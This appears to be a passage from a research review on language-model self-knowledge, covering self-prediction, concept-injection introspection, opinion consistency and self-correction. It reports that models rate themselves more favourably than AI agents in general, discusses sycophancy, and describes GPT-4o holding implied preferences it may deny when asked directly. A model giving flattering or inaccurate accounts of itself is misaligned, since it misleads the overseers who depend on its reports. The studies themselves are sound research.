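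The one clear effect of asking models about themselves was that, on tests where a high rate was harmful, their estimates were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The larger models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were not detectably better than the smaller ones at predicting their own behavior, although the data don't rule out a modest improvement.

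Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from text about them. They argue that neither pretraining nor preference training rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. This is what the missing-description argument predicts, and it resembles GPT-4's claim that counting letters is easy for a computer program. The experiment supports this explanation but doesn't establish it, because it didn't compare training stages.

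Binder's more positive result may be due to the type of question asked. The second character of a reply depends on a single computation, which a model may be able to simulate. How often a model gives in to objections depends on many computations, none of which contains the rate. Training may therefore be able to teach a model to report the first kind of fact accurately, but not the second.

Even for individual replies, training doesn't always reveal privileged access. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about how they would behave, including how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Both models improved on new claims. Each model also learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself, so the improvement evidently came from the training data.

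### Habits and rules learned in training

Models can sometimes describe habits they acquired in fine-tuning. Jan Betley and others (2025) trained models to behave in specific ways, such as writing insecure code, and found that the models could then describe the behaviour, for example by saying "The code I write is insecure". Song and colleagues propose that pretraining text may already link insecure code with statements about producing it, which would be a simpler explanation than introspection.

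Dillon Plunkett and others (2025) ruled out this kind of explanation by training models to follow rules with random weights. For example, a model choosing between flats might learn to count distance from work three times as heavily as size. No existing text could reveal these weights, yet the models reported them accurately, according to Singh and colleagues. Further training can also improve these self-reports. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may still have been recalling what they had learned about themselves in fine-tuning, rather than observing their decisions as they made them.

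A model can learn a rule before it learns to report it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes models whose decisions improved long before their reports did. The reports then became accurate quite suddenly. It cites Belinda Li and others (2025), who found that a model needs much less data to learn to explain itself than to explain another model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, reports a similar advantage when researchers train a model to interpret its own activity. It concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks but neither universal nor reliable.

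### Games that need no self-report

Models have read so many human descriptions of inner states that they can imitate introspection convincingly. Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoids this problem with two games based on methods from animal research. To do well, the model has to use information about itself, without ever having to describe itself.

In the Delegate Game, the model first sees how a simulated teammate performed on 50 questions. It then answers each new question itself or leaves it to the teammate, aiming to maximise the team's score. A model that can tell which questions it will get wrong should leave those to its teammate. Ackerman had already tested each model on all the questions, and so could compare its choices with its ability.

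Across 17 models, the choices reflected the models' own accuracy or uncertainty, even after Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty. The relationship was weak, with correlations of at most about 0.3 to 0.5, and varied between question sets. Models also relied heavily on superficial signs that a question was hard, sometimes in place of their own uncertainty. This is broadly consistent with Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK), which mostly measured general difficulty but contained some information about the particular model.

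The format of the questions also affected the results. In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an earlier report on the games, eight of 11 models improved their scores by delegating multiple-choice science questions. Only two improved by delegating factual questions with short answers. Several more did when the factual questions were made multiple-choice, perhaps because they could compare the options.

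The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can work out what it would have said. The model sees a question that it answered earlier, but not its answer. The instructions state that the answer was wrong and ask for a different one. Some answers would change anyway because the prompt is different, so Ackerman also runs a neutral version in which the earlier answer was merely lost. With *g* as the share of answers that change in the game and *n* as the share that change in the neutral version, the score is

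(*g* − *n*) / (1 − *n*)

If 60% of answers change in the game and 20% in the neutral version, the score is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. A model that always avoided its earlier answer in the game would score 1.

Newer and larger models tended to do better, but the effects were modest. Some models could have succeeded by answering more randomly. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed, on both question sets, self-prediction that the alternative strategies couldn't explain. In the earlier report, when GPT-4.1 changed its answer, it switched to its original second choice 57% of the time on science questions and 71% on factual ones, much more often than if it had chosen randomly among the other options.

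Since all three models come from OpenAI, Ackerman thinks post-training plays a key role. That is plausible, but OpenAI's models also differ from others in their pretraining. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory of calibration implies that base models can already estimate the spread of their own answers. It does not imply that they can use the estimate to play a game like this one.

### Injecting a concept

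Lindsey's experiments at Anthropic test reports of internal states more directly. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for similar prompts about other words. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought.

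The prompt was the same whether or not there was an injection, so another model reading it could not have told which trials had one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, then named the concept correctly. This order prevented the model from inferring the injection from its own output. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. Anthropic's publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

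Lindsey also injected the same patterns while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The model didn't answer "yes" more often, which suggests the injections hadn't simply made it more likely to answer "yes" to any question. It was much worse at detecting injections when the prompt didn't explain that they were possible. When it was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, its replies suggested awareness of the concept in two of 50 trials.

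### Detecting without identifying

A model can name an injected concept without detecting that anything is unusual. Adding the pattern for bread makes the word "bread" more likely, so the model may name it for that reason alone. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested detection and identification separately, using 821 concepts on two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B.

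At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of coherent trials and Llama in 32%. Neither model named the right concept in more than 14% of trials at any layer. When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 75% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The models' wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete words, whereas if the models had partial access to the content, these guesses should have resembled the injected concept.

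Two further results suggest that a model first detects something unusual and then guesses what it is, with the continuing injection pushing it towards the right word. When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, it detected injections about as often but mentioned the concept much less, especially when the injection was in a later layer. Wrong guesses also appeared about 12 words into a reply, while correct ones took as long as 43 words.

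The controls also showed that the effect is fragile. At many layers, the models reported an injection just as readily when the question was about another model. Even at a layer where this bias was weak, Qwen reported in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that the models have a limited form of introspection, because Qwen reported injections in itself more often than that.

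Singh and colleagues accept that detecting an injection requires privileged access, but question what models detect. They added trials in which the prompt, rather than an injection, pushed the model towards a concept, for instance by stating that the model was obsessed with it. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often classified these trials as injections. Even when the researchers offered "textual manipulation" as an answer, the models could not reliably tell it from an injection. Their reports therefore seem to reflect irregularity of any kind, whether it comes from the prompt or from inside the network.

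Singh and colleagues also require a model to represent its own state as a state, not merely react to it. A simple program could accurately print "my activations were altered" whenever some number exceeded a threshold, without monitoring itself in any interesting sense. Their requirement is reasonable for claims about self-awareness, but a model needs only to draw on its internal state to report a fact about itself, and models can do this crudely.

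Models can also have information that their outputs don't show. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during one exchange, removed it, and then asked the model about it. The probability of "yes" was 0.3%, compared with 0.2% without an injection. When the prompt included a document explaining how models could introspect, the probability was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without. The researchers also read the model's predictions at each layer and found a strong "yes" signal around layer 60 of 64, which weakened sharply before the output.

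The document's content is only part of the explanation. With a vaguer question about whether some concept seemed salient, meaningless filler text of the same length gave the highest accuracy, 84%, when guessing would give 50%. In a larger Llama model, the explanatory document reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that either pretraining or post-training might suppress the signal, but they didn't test which.

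### When the ability appears

Base models seem unable to detect injected concepts reliably. Lindsey tested several and found that they generally gave many false alarms. None identified injected concepts more often than it raised a false alarm. Versions of Claude with the same pretraining but different post-training also performed differently, so pretraining alone can't explain the results.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Lindsey co-authored, traced the ability through training. The Gemma 3 27B base model reported an injection in about 40% of trials that had one and 42% of trials that didn't. Its answers therefore contained no information about its state, as we would expect if it were continuing a dialogue in which either reply was plausible.

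The researchers then tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers released checkpoints from each stage of training. The base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning both gave many false alarms. DPO, the form of preference training that compares a chosen answer with a rejected one, was the first stage after which the model detected injections with almost no false alarms. To find out why, the researchers ran their own training experiments:

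| Version of OLMo 3.1 32B | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Official supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 points |
| Official DPO | +9.8 points |
| New DPO after supervised fine-tuning | +14.4 points |
| New DPO directly on the base model | +8.4 points |
| More supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers | −13.5 points |
| New DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 points |

Training on the preferred answers alone didn't produce the ability to detect injections, so the comparison between better and worse answers mattered more than the text of the better ones. The subject of the preference data mattered little, since each type was enough by itself to produce some ability and leaving out any one type didn't remove it. These results are better evidence about training stages than comparisons between commercial models, because the researchers changed one part of the training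 at a time. The ability was still weak, and the official DPO version both detected and named the concept in only 3.5% of trials.

Preference training has opposite effects on two kinds of self-knowledge. The Mistral model that Nakkiran and colleagues tested was badly calibrated after DPO, but DPO made OLMo more accurate at answering a question about its activations.

Macar and colleagues also identified part of the mechanism in Gemma. Some components late in the network, which they call gates, promote the answer "No" by default. An injection activates many earlier components, which suppress the gates and make the answer "Yes" possible. When the researchers disabled the most important gates' response to the injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The gates' response was much weaker in the base model, so post-training seems to have developed this part of the mechanism. Some of the earlier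 components represent ordinary subjects, such as geology when the injected concept was granite, and presumably come from pretraining.

Post-training also limits this ability. When the researchers removed the internal pattern that makes Gemma refuse requests, its detection rate at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They suggest that training models to deny having thoughts suppressed accurate reports as well as false ones. Adding a single trained vector to the model's activations at every step raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts outside the vector's training data, without adding false alarms, so the model evidently had most of the necessary machinery before the vector was trained.

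### Is the missing text to blame?

The lack of text about a particular model is a good explanation for its generic self-descriptions. A model that has read about AI assistants, but not about itself, should make much the same predictions about itself as about AI assistants in general, and Blandfort and Pawar found that it did. Binder and Plunkett showed that a model can learn some of the missing facts when developers train it on them.

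Training a model on facts about itself can make those facts outdated. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the recorded behaviour, but the training also changed how they behaved. Suppose a model gives in to 30% of objections and learns to report that figure, but the training lowers the actual rate to 20%. Its report would then be accurate only for its behaviour before training. The improvement also didn't transfer broadly to other tests, so the models had learned particular facts rather than a general way of finding them.

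Missing training text is a weaker explanation for failures to detect injected concepts. Preference training on ordinary subjects made detection possible, even though it included no descriptions of the model's activations. Removing a pattern associated with refusal made detection about six times as frequent. Gemma had more information than it reported, so the limit came partly from how post-training had taught it to answer.

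Missing text also doesn't explain why models describe themselves more favourably than they describe AI agents in general. Preference training could cause this by rewarding reassuring answers, but so could pretraining on text in which people describe themselves favourably. Asking base models Blandfort and Pawar's questions would help distinguish these explanations, if the models could follow the format.

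A model's habits may also be harder to report than its current state because they are patterns across many replies. A model could describe them accurately without introspection by reading a record of its past behaviour, but it would have no obvious advantage over an outsider with the same record. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models their own records, Claude Sonnet 4 made better predictions from those records than the models did.

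## Why do a model's stated opinions vary?

A model can give two different opinions because it chooses its words partly at random, or because a change in the question's wording shifts its answer. Post-training seems to reduce the random variation. The pattern of wording effects depends partly on the base model, but some effects become strong only after post-training.

### Chance and wording

Researchers have to ask each version of a question several times to separate the effect of wording from the randomness in a model's answers. Suppose a model supports a policy in 80% of its answers to one wording and 40% of its answers to another. Two answers to the first wording will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), and two answers to the second will differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), for an average of 40%. An answer to the first wording will differ from an answer to the second 56% of the time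 (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4), and the extra 16 points are the effect of the wording.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave eight models a survey of 42 questions on subjects such as human nature, morality and authority, with 119 positions offered in all. Each model took the survey ten times, with no memory of its earlier answers. On average, two runs of the same model differed on 13% of the questions. The figure ranged from 5% for Claude Opus 5 to 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

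Runs of two different models differed on 22% of the questions. That figure includes each model's own variation, as does the 56% in the example. If all eight models had identical tendencies, their runs would still have differed on 13% of the questions, so stable differences between the models account for only about 9 of the 22 percentage points.

A model that gave its usual answer to every yes/no question 93% of the time would score 13%, but so would a model that answered 11 of the 42 questions at random and gave the same answer every time on the rest. The second model is probably closer to the truth, because all eight models responded identically in every run on 53 of the 119 positions.

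Not all of the 13% is random. The researchers shuffled the options before every call. This keeps any tendency to pick the first option from looking like an opinion, but it also makes a model with that tendency vary its answers more between runs.

Rewording made little difference to the models' scores on the other questionnaire. When the researchers paraphrased all 18 items, the new scores correlated at 0.99 with the old ones and differed by an average of 0.15 on a 0-to-5 scale. Each score averages several items over ten runs, though, so shifts on single items could have cancelled out.

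Individual judgements can be much more fragile. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined earlier tests in which models chose between two moral options. Changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected the answers. The way the earlier tests presented the options had also biased their results, and Oh and Demberg conclude that previous claims about models' moral judgements do not hold. The many-authors argument doesn't easily explain the effect of labels, because a label gives almost no clue about who is writing and at most makes the text look more like an exam.

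Wording affects factual answers too. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, paraphrased about 53,000 multiple-choice questions five times each and gave them to 34 models. They always took the model's most probable answer and kept the options in the same order, so neither chance nor option order could have caused the answers to change. The ranking of the models stayed fairly stable, but accuracy fell significantly on the paraphrased questions. One possible reason is that the models had seen the original questions in training. Nearly all the models had been through post-training, which evidently hadn't removed their sensitivity to wording.

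### Short answers and long ones

Most surveys ask a model for a letter or a short phrase, but users often receive several paragraphs. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) tested whether models favour the same values in short and long answers. The study gave 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food, to the base and post-trained versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

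For the short answers, each model chose between two actions. The dataset links each action to a set of values. Disclosing an illness, for example, might express honesty and courage, while keeping it secret expresses privacy and independence. Nair and Wang treated each choice as a win for one team of values over another. They then used a rating system from multiplayer video games to estimate how strongly the model favoured each of 301 values.

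For the long answers, Nair and Wang asked the model for 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those that reflected the values it preferred. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and values that tended to appear earlier got higher scores. Nair and Wang then calculated how closely the scores from long answers followed those from short ones.

The correlation was very weak in the base models. Post-training raised it modestly, but it remained low. Post-trained models were also more consistent across ten long answers to the same dilemma. But on 63 questions about public issues such as guns and automation, post-training did not consistently improve the agreement between answers with different numbers of arguments.

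The results don't show which training method helped. Mistral's post-trained model, which had only supervised fine-tuning, was among the least consistent. That would fit the idea that preference training makes opinions steadier, but OLMo was trained with DPO, a form of preference training, and also did poorly.

Post-training may improve the correlation partly by teaching the model to follow the instruction to put its preferred values first, without changing its opinions. A base model that ignores this instruction will order its arguments in some other way, so its long and short answers will seem to conflict even if its preferences are stable.

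### Why another study found base models more consistent

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used GPT-4 to write questions on topics such as euthanasia and women's rights. Including paraphrases and translations, they had about 8,000 questions in four languages. They compared each model's answers across paraphrases of the same question and across different questions on the same topic. For the post-trained models, they also compared answers across languages, and multiple-choice answers with open-ended ones. Most of the models had between 34 and 70 billion parameters.

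The base models were generally more consistent than their post-trained versions. On related questions about US topics, inconsistency averaged 0.12 for the Llama 3 70B base model and 0.19 for the post-trained version, out of a maximum of 0.46. The one exception was Llama 3 across paraphrases, where the post-trained version was more consistent. Post-training also made consistency vary more between topics. The post-trained Llama 3 had an inconsistency score of 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia, compared with roughly 0.1 and 0.2 for its base model.

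The conflict with Nair and Wang probably comes from the measure. Moore and colleagues did not sample repeated answers to the multiple-choice questions. They recorded the probability that a model gave to each option and calculated how far those probabilities moved. Their measure builds on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which for two sets of probabilities *P* and *Q* is

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*)

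Here *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, and KL(*P* ‖ *M*) is the sum over the options of *P* × log₂(*P*/*M*). The divergence is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the model moves from complete certainty in one answer to complete certainty in the other. The table applies it to two imaginary models:

| | Undecided model | Decided model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "support", first wording | 52% | 95% |
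| Probability of "support", second wording | 48% | 70% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.001 | 0.085 |
| Does the most likely answer change? | Yes | No |
| Chance that sampled answers to the two wordings differ | 50% | 32% |

The undecided model is far more consistent when measured by divergence, but less consistent to a user who asks both questions, because its answers contradict each other half the time. Moore and colleagues wanted a measure that treats a switch between two uncertain answers as less serious than a switch between two certain ones. That aim is reasonable, but the measure favours models that give every option a similar probability.

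Both results can be right if base models are more like the undecided model. That similarity is an inference, because Moore and colleagues don't report how evenly the base models divided their probabilities. It fits the narrow range of the Llama 3 base model's scores, since a model that is never very sure of any answer can't shift its probabilities far. Those scores ran from 0.07 to 0.20 across topics, while the post-trained model's ran from 0 to 0.45.

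Divergence also can't test the many-authors argument's prediction, since a model that split 60–40 under every wording would score zero for inconsistency. Repeated sampling is the better test, and its results suggest that post-training makes answers more consistent. Nair and Wang's models gave the same answer more often after post-training, and Lopez-Sola and colleagues ran the Llama 3.1 70B base model twice as many times as its post-trained version because the base model's answers varied more.

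### A change of character

Models' stated opinions still depend on context after post-training. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave models a one-sentence identity before the 42-question survey. "You are a philosopher" moved the models towards the view that reality is fundamentally spiritual, and "You are a tax accountant" moved them towards hierarchical authority. The identity of an accountant who helps clients evade taxes changed the most positions. The philosopher identity didn't affect whether the models described the world as good, safe, enticing or alive, and the two tax identities affected this only slightly.

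Conversation had a wider effect. After two copies of a model exchanged 60 messages on subjects they chose, the models rated the world more highly on all four scales. They also became more sympathetic to moral relativism and less likely to explain the world in mechanical terms. The instructions for the conversation alone produced smaller shifts.

We would expect both results if a post-trained model still adjusts its opinions to the character the context suggests. But the researchers did not give the same identities to a base model, so the experiment can't show how much post-training weakened the effect.

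Context doesn't always change a model's answers in the intended way. Moore and colleagues added the name of a value, such as "universalism", to questions from a standard values questionnaire. Unrelated values affected the answers more than the relevant one did. Evidently, a single word can change a model's answer for no sensible reason.

### Preferences that fit together

A model's opinions can also be consistent in the sense that its preferences form a ranking. If it prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, it should prefer *x* to *z*. If it prefers *z* to *x* instead, its preferences form a cycle. If preferences were chosen at random, a quarter of all sets of three options would contain a cycle.

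In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. Larger models had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, these appeared in less than 1% of the sets of outcomes tested.

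The researchers also tested whether a single scale of value could account for all of a model's choices. They gave each outcome an average value μ and a variance σ², which allows for some randomness, and estimated both from the model's answers. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* has an average value of 1, *y* has an average of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time. These scales predicted choices that the researchers had held back, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models.

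Models could produce this result even if their answers depended heavily on format, because Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. Suppose a model chooses *x* 90% of the time when *x* comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. The combined figure is 70%, which looks like a clear preference for *x* despite the large effect of order. A model that always chose the first option would seem indifferent rather than inconsistent. The experiment therefore shows that large models have stable average preferences, but it doesn't show that any one answer is reliable.

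A model's preferences can also be coherent in one question format but conflict with its answers in another. GPT-4o's choices between pairs of outcomes implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers note that the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly.

Larger models also had preferences more similar to one another's, whichever company made them. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping pretraining data causes this. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and companies also post-train their models towards similar ideals of a helpful assistant. Comparing models by size can't separate these explanations.

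### Exchanging the fine-tuning data

The most direct evidence on the origin of wording effects comes from the experiment in which Itzhak and colleagues swapped fine-tuning data between two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. One dataset, Tulu-2, consists of conversations between users and assistants, and the other, Flan, combines more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers fine-tuned each model on each dataset with three random seeds, which produced 12 models.

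They then measured 32 cognitive biases by comparing answers to a neutral question and a loaded one. In the test for anchoring, the neutral version asks a manager how much to allocate to some purpose. The loaded version first asks whether the allocation will be more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the average answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. A positive score means the loaded wording moved the answer in the expected direction.

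Each model's 32 scores form a profile. The average distance between profiles was 1.18 for models with the same base and 1.33 for models with different bases, so a shared base made the profiles about 11% closer. Sharing fine-tuning data made them only about 4% closer. An algorithm given more detailed profiles, but no information about how the models had been trained, sorted them into two groups that matched the two base models with only two exceptions.

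The base model therefore mattered more than the choice of dataset, but neither made a large difference. Chance also had a considerable effect. Even averaged over three seeds, the scores of models trained on their original data correlated at only 0.49 (OLMo) and 0.59 (T5) with those of the developers' own fine-tuned versions.

Itzhak and colleagues also tested versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and the biases again followed the base model. This strengthens the result because Llama 2 and Mistral have much more similar architectures than OLMo and T5, so a difference in design is a less likely explanation. The developers had also updated all of the models' parameters rather than a small added set.

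The base models themselves showed almost none of the biases for which the researchers published a direct comparison. One was the certainty effect, an excessive preference for sure outcomes over gambles. Another was belief bias, in which a person judges an argument by whether its conclusion is believable:

| Bias | OLMo base | OLMo fine-tuned | T5 base | T5 fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
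| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

All six fine-tuned scores differed significantly from zero, but only one base score did. On the certainty effect and on belief bias with valid arguments, fine-tuning moved OLMo and T5 in opposite directions. Most models kept their base model's direction when trained on the other dataset. The direction of a bias therefore seems to come from the base model and its strength from fine-tuning.

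Itzhak and colleagues interpret this as a latent bias that fine-tuning brings out. The base scores could also be low because the model barely responds to the question. It would then give similar answers to the neutral and loaded versions, so its bias score would be near zero. If so, fine-tuning would reveal the bias mainly by teaching the model to do the task. Either way, somebody using the base model would rarely encounter the bias.

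Vanessa Cheung and others (2025) found that models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. Most models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip when the question was reversed. The researchers compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that these biases probably came from training the models to be chatbots, which happens after pretraining.

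This is consistent with the exchange experiment, which mainly compared fine-tuned models with one another. That comparison can show which differences between models come from the base model, but it would miss a bias that all fine-tuning adds. If every kind of chat training made models more likely to answer "no", all 12 models would shift in the same direction and could still cluster by base model. The experiment also didn't include preference training.

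### Does next-token prediction lack backward links?

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* that next-token prediction learns links that run forward through text but not the backward links needed to enforce consistency. If that is right, better training data would not fully fix the inconsistency.

In their experiments, models compared every pair in a set, for instance judging which of two historical figures came first or which of two cities was further east. If a model puts A before B, B before C and C before A, at least one answer is wrong. The inconsistency score estimates how many answers would have to change to remove every such loop.

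Inconsistency scores ranged from 0% for GPT-4o, on the positions of 20 US cities, to 89.7% for DeepSeek-V2-16B, on whether one US state was east or west of another. Even the much larger Qwen3-235B scored about 79% on the same task. Many of the east–west errors came from comparing negative longitudes, so they were failures of arithmetic rather than of linking statements. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 stayed below 10% on all the real-world sets.

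The paper only briefly suggests the argument about backward links, and none of its experiments varied the training objective. All of these models learned by next-token prediction, so the objective alone can't explain why some were almost perfectly consistent and others contradicted themselves constantly. Reasoning before answering also seems to help. When Lin and colleagues described a fictional map by giving each place's position relative to the previous one, GPT-4o got about 72% of the relations wrong. The reasoning model o4-mini got no more than about 3% wrong, although it also writes one token at a time.

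A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. The pretraining loss never compares a model's answers to two related questions. This matters less for facts, because true statements agree with one another, so a model that learns them becomes consistent. Different authors' opinions often conflict, so learning them doesn't make a model's own opinions consistent.

### Training for consistency

Pretraining doesn't compare a model's answers to different wordings of the same question, but later training can. Harsh Raj and others (2025) developed Chain of Guidance, a series of prompts that leads a model to give matching answers to differently worded versions of a question, and fine-tuned models on the resulting questions and answers. The fine-tuned models were more than twice as consistent as before, including on datasets outside their training. The questions were factual, so the results don't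 show that the same method would stabilise opinions.

Alex Irpan and others (2025) used a similar idea against sycophancy. They recorded a model's answer to a plain question, then added an irrelevant cue, such as a hint that the user favoured another answer, and trained the model to give its original answer. A second method trained the model's internal activations to match instead of its words. Both methods reduced sycophancy in Gemini 2.5 Flash by about the same amount.

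Developers don't need an answer key because the model supplies its own target answers, but the training also preserves the model's mistakes. If a model answers 60% of plain questions correctly, training it to ignore misleading hints can bring its accuracy on hinted questions back to 60%, but doesn't teach it to correct the other 40%. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that is perfectly consistent but useless because it places every country at the North Pole and gives each an area of one square metre.

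Opinion questions often have no right answer to preserve, so this kind of training locks in whichever view the model happened to give to the plain question. Developers also have to decide which differences between questions should not affect the answer. A user's opinion is irrelevant to the date of a battle but may be relevant to career advice. As Moore and colleagues point out, somebody can oppose euthanasia morally but not legally, so a model that answers the moral and legal questions differently hasn't necessarily contradicted itself.

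## Why do models miss their own mistakes?

Models often leave a mistake in their own answer that they would correct in a user's message. Pretraining gives them some ability to notice and fix errors, but most models seldom use it on their own work until further training teaches them to. Noticing an error is also easier for them than fixing it.

### Detecting, locating and repairing

To correct itself, a model has to detect that something is wrong, locate the error and repair it. False alarms matter too, because a model that flags a right answer as an error may replace it with a wrong one. Suppose a model gets 90% of questions right. On review, it repairs half of its wrong answers, which gains 5 points, but it also changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones, which loses 4.5 points. The net gain is only half a point, and a more accurate model would have more right answers to lose.

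Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models became less accurate overall when they reviewed their answers and tried again, for up to two rounds, without outside help. On grade-school math, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% and Llama 2's from 62.0% to 36.5%. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of these problems. When it did change an answer, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one.

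Earlier studies had reported large improvements, but they used the answer key to stop the model from revising its answer once it was right. With the key, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.8% to 89.7% on a five-option multiple-choice test of common sense. Guessing among the remaining options on its two retries would have raised its score to 87.9%. Without the key, its score fell to 41.8%.

Reviewing also takes extra computation, which a model could use in other ways. When three copies of GPT-3.5 criticized one another's answers, using six responses per problem, they got 83.2% of the math problems right. A majority vote among six independent answers got 85.3% right.

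These models are now three years old, and reasoning models behave differently. But Huang and colleagues' finding that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct does not settle which step of self-correction fails. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measures detection, location and repair separately on 500 math problems per model. A Claude model detected only 10% of its errors but corrected more than a quarter of them. Evidently a model can repair an error without detecting it, presumably by solving the problem again and getting a different answer. With repeated rounds of reflection, the same model corrected 61% of its errors.

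The strongest of the three models, from DeepSeek, corrected the smallest share of its errors, 17%. The paper proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which are harder to correct. That may be right, but DeepSeek's model made only 30 errors, so 17% is five corrections. Its few errors would also tend to be on the hardest problems. All three models were worse at correcting an error when given a hint about where it was. Another model call produced the hints, so some of them may have pointed to the wrong step.

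### The same error in a user's message

A model might fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge to do so. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. The errors ranged from trivial ones like 1 + 1 = 3 to faulty steps in long solutions. If a model corrects an error in the user's message but not the same error in its own reply, it must have the necessary knowledge.

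The measure of the gap is

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

where accuracy is the share of problems on which the model still reaches the right answer. Across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training, the gap averaged 64.5%. A model that recovered from 80% of users' errors and 28.4% of its own would have this gap, but so would one that recovered from 20% and 7.1%. The gap was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, and it averaged 62.8% on tests of logic and of keeping track of objects. It fits Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own.

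Adding "Wait" after the faulty reply reduced the gap by 89.3% on average, without any training. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of its own errors, and adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3%. With reasoning on, it recovered from 89.4%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

Every problem in the benchmark contains an error, so a model that reconsidered everything would do well on it. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how many right answers "Wait" would cause models to change to wrong ones. Such changes were the main problem in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

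Planted errors may also exaggerate how much authorship matters. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have been unable to recognise the rest wherever they appeared, so Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch.

In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning and let the models continue. A range of open-weight models recovered, including some without training in long reasoning. They sometimes acknowledged the error and sometimes carried on with the right value without mentioning it. There could still be a large gap between how often models correct their own errors and how often they correct a user's, because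 a model can correct many of its own and still correct far more of a user's. It may also be easier to recover halfway through a solution than after giving a final answer, when the natural next step is to stop.

### Is fine-tuning to blame for the gap?

Tsui attributes the gap to the examples used in supervised fine-tuning. People who write or rate example answers prefer polished ones, so few of the examples include a mistake and its correction. In five common fine-tuning datasets, the median example contained no words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two datasets of reasoning models' output, the medians were 30 and 170.

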